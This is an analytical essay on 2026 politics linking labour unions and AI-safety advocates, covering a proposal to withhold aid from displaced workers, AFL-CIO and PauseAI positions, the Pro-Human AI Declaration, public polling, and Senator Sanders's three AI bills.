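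Events in 2026 make this reply look weak. Investors have kept funding the automation they expect, without waiting for mass unemployment to prove that it works. The best agents became far better at freelance work in about a year, with little effect on total employment. In July, Anthropic's most capable model had no outside customers. AI capabilities seem to be advancing well before workers are displaced, so a movement that waits for displacement may miss its chance to limit those capabilities.

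A labour-led ban might also stop alignment research. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that workers could come to see this research as a step towards the systems that replace them, and try to ban it. That worry would be reasonable, since more reliable agents need fewer people to supervise them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would learn to distinguish alignment research from the research they want to ban.

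### The trouble with withholding help

Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "ethically dubious", at the very least. They defend it by arguing that people generally accept automation as a permissible way to harm workers. Firms may replace staff with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation has made almost everyone better off in the long run. Letting automation harm workers therefore seems less bad than letting accidents happen.

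This justification works for an insurer that automates claims to cut its prices. It works much less well for a campaigner who opposes benefits for a claims handler so that she will be angry enough to march. The campaigner also hopes to halt the technology before it delivers many of its long-run gains, which were supposed to be a large part of the justification for the harm.

Mass unemployment could make catastrophe more likely, too. Sterri and Skjelbred mention skilled people who turn to violence after losing their careers, voters who turn to authoritarian leaders, and rising tension between countries, which could lead to nuclear war or make a treaty on AI harder to reach. Let $q$ be the amount by which withholding help raises the chance of a ban, $r$ the amount by which a ban would lower the probability of catastrophe, and $s$ the probability of catastrophe that the turmoil adds. Even someone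 who ignored the workers' suffering should withhold help only if

$$q\,r > s$$

Suppose a ban would lower catastrophic AI risk by 10 percentage points, and withholding help for displaced workers made the ban 5 points more likely. Withholding help would then lower the expected risk by half a percentage point, unless the resulting turmoil raised it by more than that. Nobody knows any of these numbers, but withholding help would certainly cause hardship and might not lead to a ban.

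In practice, a union also has little reason to trust allies who fought against its members' benefits. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this and suggest having some safety advocates speed up automation while others befriend the unions. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate in secret, and the plan would fail if the public found out.

The idea is better without its corollary. Safety advocates could back both wage insurance and a ban, and accept that some workers will stop campaigning once they have the insurance. The campaign would have less anger behind it, but the advocates would gain allies who had a reason to believe them.

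### What American unions ask for

If Sterri and Skjelbred are right about labour movements, there should be early signs in what unions demand. The AFL-CIO is the largest American federation, with 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Its main statement on the subject, AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers mostly what happens at work:

- employers should negotiate with unions before they introduce AI;
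- workers who lose jobs to it should get advance notice, income support and retraining;
- a person should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal those on hiring, pay and dismissal;
- workers should be free to override an AI system's decision, especially where safety is at stake;
- unions should have a say in AI research that taxpayers fund.

The federation also wants employers to test AI systems before and during use, and liability for those that harm workers or the public. It does not ask for a pause or a limit on compute, and neither do the resolutions from its June 2026 convention listed in North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Delegates called for bargaining over new technology and protections for workers whom AI might replace. They also want Congress to restore Trade Adjustment Assistance. Union leaders have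 thus responded to AI by asking for the kind of help that Sterri and Skjelbred's plan might withhold.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed freeze on data centres has divided unions. Leaders of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the two big teachers' unions joined him at a press conference in April (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). But only two of the union leaders there explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). They came from National Nurses United, which has endorsed the bill, and the flight attendants' union, which had not formally done so by June. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers said she had stood with Sanders but that her union "did not call for the moratorium".

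The electricians' union told its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against it. The building trades see data centres as some of the best work available, and their federation has partnered with OpenAI and Microsoft to build sites and train workers. Construction unions can also bring supporters to council meetings in towns where a project is unpopular. Their opposition helped defeat bills regulating data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. At its convention, the AFL-CIO settled on asking for union labour on data-centre construction and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, which gives the building trades most of what they want.

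Sterri and Skjelbred could fairly answer that the shock hasn't come yet, and that unions would ask for more if a fifth of their members were out of work. They may be right, but AI would not put everyone out of work at once, and the people building its data centres would probably be among the last to lose their jobs. A nurse and an electrician in the same federation could therefore have opposite interests in a freeze.

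### What the two camps have signed together

A ban on superintelligence is easier to agree on than a ban on construction. In March 2026, unions and safety groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. Individual signatories include Yoshua Bengio, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

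On superintelligence and control, they want:

- a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support;
- no systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction;
- an off-switch for powerful systems;
- independent review, before development, of highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control.

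On work, they want:

- broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates;
- democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work.

A legislator could start drafting a bill from the first list, but the second is vague enough to mean a basic income, a 3% tax or almost nothing. The declaration contains no demand for retraining, wage insurance or notice of layoffs, although its preamble condemns a race to replace people in most jobs.

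This imbalance may explain why the coalition could be so wide. No company is selling superintelligence yet, so prohibiting it would not reduce a teacher's or an actor's pay today, but an electrician could lose the next contract to a freeze on data centres. The signatures also show less support than they seem to, because the AFL-CIO Tech Institute is only one part of the AFL-CIO, whose own principles do not call for the prohibition.

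PauseAI uses job loss similarly. Its *AI is not just coming for your job* opens with the threat to office workers, calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and moves on to extinction. The group is collecting workers' stories and seeking alliances with unions. But it demands a pause on the most dangerous systems until independent evaluators accept that they are safe, and it says explicitly that this is not a campaign to save any one job. A claims handler who joined would help delay the next model, but the campaign asks for nothing that would help her if she had already lost her job to an existing one.

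Some people on the labour side accept the link between the two issues anyway. In *Is AI’s brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*, published in the labour paper People's World, David Krueger, a researcher who works with PauseAI, says that "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power". This puts the argument about gradual disempowerment in terms a union member would recognise, and it is probably a better basis for an alliance than a warning about extinction that also mentions jobs.

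### Who gives way in a joint bill?

Leicht warns that the political energy generated by job loss may be wasted. He thinks the issue is unusually powerful because everybody understands losing a job, and because earlier waves of automation and trade did lasting damage to places like Appalachia. He expects politicians to act whether or not they have good ideas, and to adapt old ones if they don't. They might restrict automated ports, break up partnerships between AI developers and big technology companies, or impose tariffs meant to create jobs that AI can't do. These measures would do little for most office workers and wouldn't make frontier models safer.

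Leicht's complaint that politicians had no workable proposals is partly out of date, since Congress now has detailed bills on taxes, public ownership and oversight. But his prediction has held up fairly well, because the measures that have passed are mostly local limits on data centres, which do little for either jobs or safety. He suggests combining weak proposals into stronger packages, such as pairing barriers to AI adoption with incentives to build tools that help workers. The barriers would then allow time to develop those tools.

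In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he also worries that if safety advocates join a popular movement about everything, it would end up dropping existential risk and could damage safety experts' credibility with policymakers. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that safety advocates can never match the industry's money and influence without allying with larger groups. Some evidence supports McCoy. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March drew a couple of hundred people at most, and in a 2025 poll existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million.

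Both could be right about the risks and still disagree about the odds. Let $p$ be the chance that safety advocates get their measure passed alone, $P$ the chance that a coalition passes a bill, and $k$ the chance that the safety measure is still in the bill when it passes. Joining is worthwhile when

$$P\,k > p$$

If a group's measure has a 2% chance of passing alone and a coalition's bill has a 20% chance, the group should join as long as its measure has more than a one-in-ten chance of surviving the negotiations. Leicht thinks the chance of surviving the negotiations is low, while McCoy thinks the chance of passing alone is close to zero.

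The little evidence on $k$ is encouraging for safety advocates. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act kept their discussion draft's oversight provisions but seem to have dropped its workforce provisions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes specific demands about superintelligence and vague ones about work. In both cases the workers' side had more reason to complain of dilution. Two cases don't settle much, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the declaration, has long campaigned on catastrophic risk. A bill that unions wrote might dilute the safety demands instead.

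### What do worried people support?

A coalition also needs voters. Nobody seems to have published a good study of whether people who fear for their jobs would choose a pause or a limit on compute over retraining and income support, though several studies come close.

Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers a video of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. The video affected workers' support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is a hint that people who see AI do their work think first about limiting it. But in Battiston and colleagues' own experiment, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. The policy options in that experiment also included robot taxes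 and tax credits, but not a pause.

Telling people that transformative AI is near seems to change their views little. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that placed its arrival anywhere from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that forecasts of an earlier arrival made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but left their support for retraining and a basic income about the same. This result counts against Sterri and Skjelbred's expectation that a well-founded fear of automation will mobilise workers almost as well as automation itself.

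Opinion polls show more support for stopping AI, but their questions are easier because respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a HarrisX poll of workers earning under $50,000, in which 70% said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. In a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, reported in Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and 9% disagreed. The institute promotes the principles it was testing, and its published results do not separate people who fear for their jobs from everyone else.

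British workers seem to want some of both sets of demands. A King's College London study found that over two-thirds of them were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, and it found strong public support for both tighter regulation and government-backed retraining (reported in Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*).

Fear of losing one's own job may not be the main reason people want slower AI. In a poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 79% of people aged 65 and over said that AI is advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. Most of them have retired, though they may be thinking of their grandchildren's jobs or of something else.

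A better study would show a random subset of workers that AI can do their job, then make all the workers choose between policy packages with stated costs, such as a one-year pause that raises prices or wage insurance that raises taxes. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, does part of this by assigning people to different videos and measuring their views on both AI regulation and redistribution. Until someone runs the full study, the safest guess is that most worried people would accept both kinds of measure, and that many would take whichever came first.

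### Sanders's three bills

Sanders has come closer than anyone else in Congress to putting both sets of demands into one programme. In 2026 he proposed three bills, each of which would change the prospects of the other two. One would halt data centre construction until Congress passes laws on safety and jobs. Another would create a public fund holding half the shares of the largest AI companies. The third would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator is ready.

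| If Congress passed | Effect on the moratorium | Effect on the fund | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | – | Slower growth would probably lower its value | Less new compute for anyone trying to break it |
| Fund | Could meet the condition that the public share in AI wealth, so the freeze could end sooner | – | The public's votes could help enforce it, but the dividend gives people a reason to oppose it |
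| Ban | Its model reviews could meet part of the safety condition | Would lower its value, perhaps permanently | – |

The bills are more compatible than they first appear, because the fund and the ban could be among the laws that would end the moratorium. If Congress passed the moratorium first, technology companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to stop fighting the other bills. The moratorium would have less to achieve if it passed last.

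Money is the coalition's weak point. In *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, finds it strange that Sanders expects a $7 trillion fund while he tries to block the industry's development. The conflict is real, though a freeze might also raise the profits of companies that already own data centres, because nobody could build new ones to compete with them. Sanders's office says in its announcement of the fund that $1,000 a year is only the start, and that the fund could help guarantee everyone health care, education and housing if AI companies keep growing as fast as many analysts expect. The ban and the moratorium would make that growth less likely.

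The announcement also says that if the companies lost value, they, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have invested no money, but people who had come to rely on the payments would get less.

The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan objects to the fund from the left. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, he argues that it would teach Americans to think like investors in companies whose profits rise as they automate jobs and approach superintelligence. He thinks the fund would reduce inequality somewhat, but Americans would lose the will to prevent AI's other harms. He compares them to union pension trustees, whose duty to earn a return can override their politics. He would rather regulate and tax the companies.

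Nolan's worry becomes more serious as the payment grows. His alternative, a tax on AI, is safer because nobody would be watching a share price, but it has some of the same problem because it also raises less when AI shrinks.

The ban's penalties also conflict with public ownership. A company that broke the prohibition would face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. If the public owned half of that company, the government would have to destroy an asset belonging to its citizens, so officials might hesitate. But the public's directors would have a strong reason to keep the company within the law.

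The programme's biggest political problem is the moratorium, which some of the unions it needs are lobbying to defeat. Sanders could offer builders guaranteed work on power lines and housing, or drop the moratorium and keep the other two bills. The ban resembles a demand that the teachers' and actors' unions have already signed, and it would not directly forbid any construction. If the dividend were a fixed payment, its supporters would have much less reason to turn against the ban.
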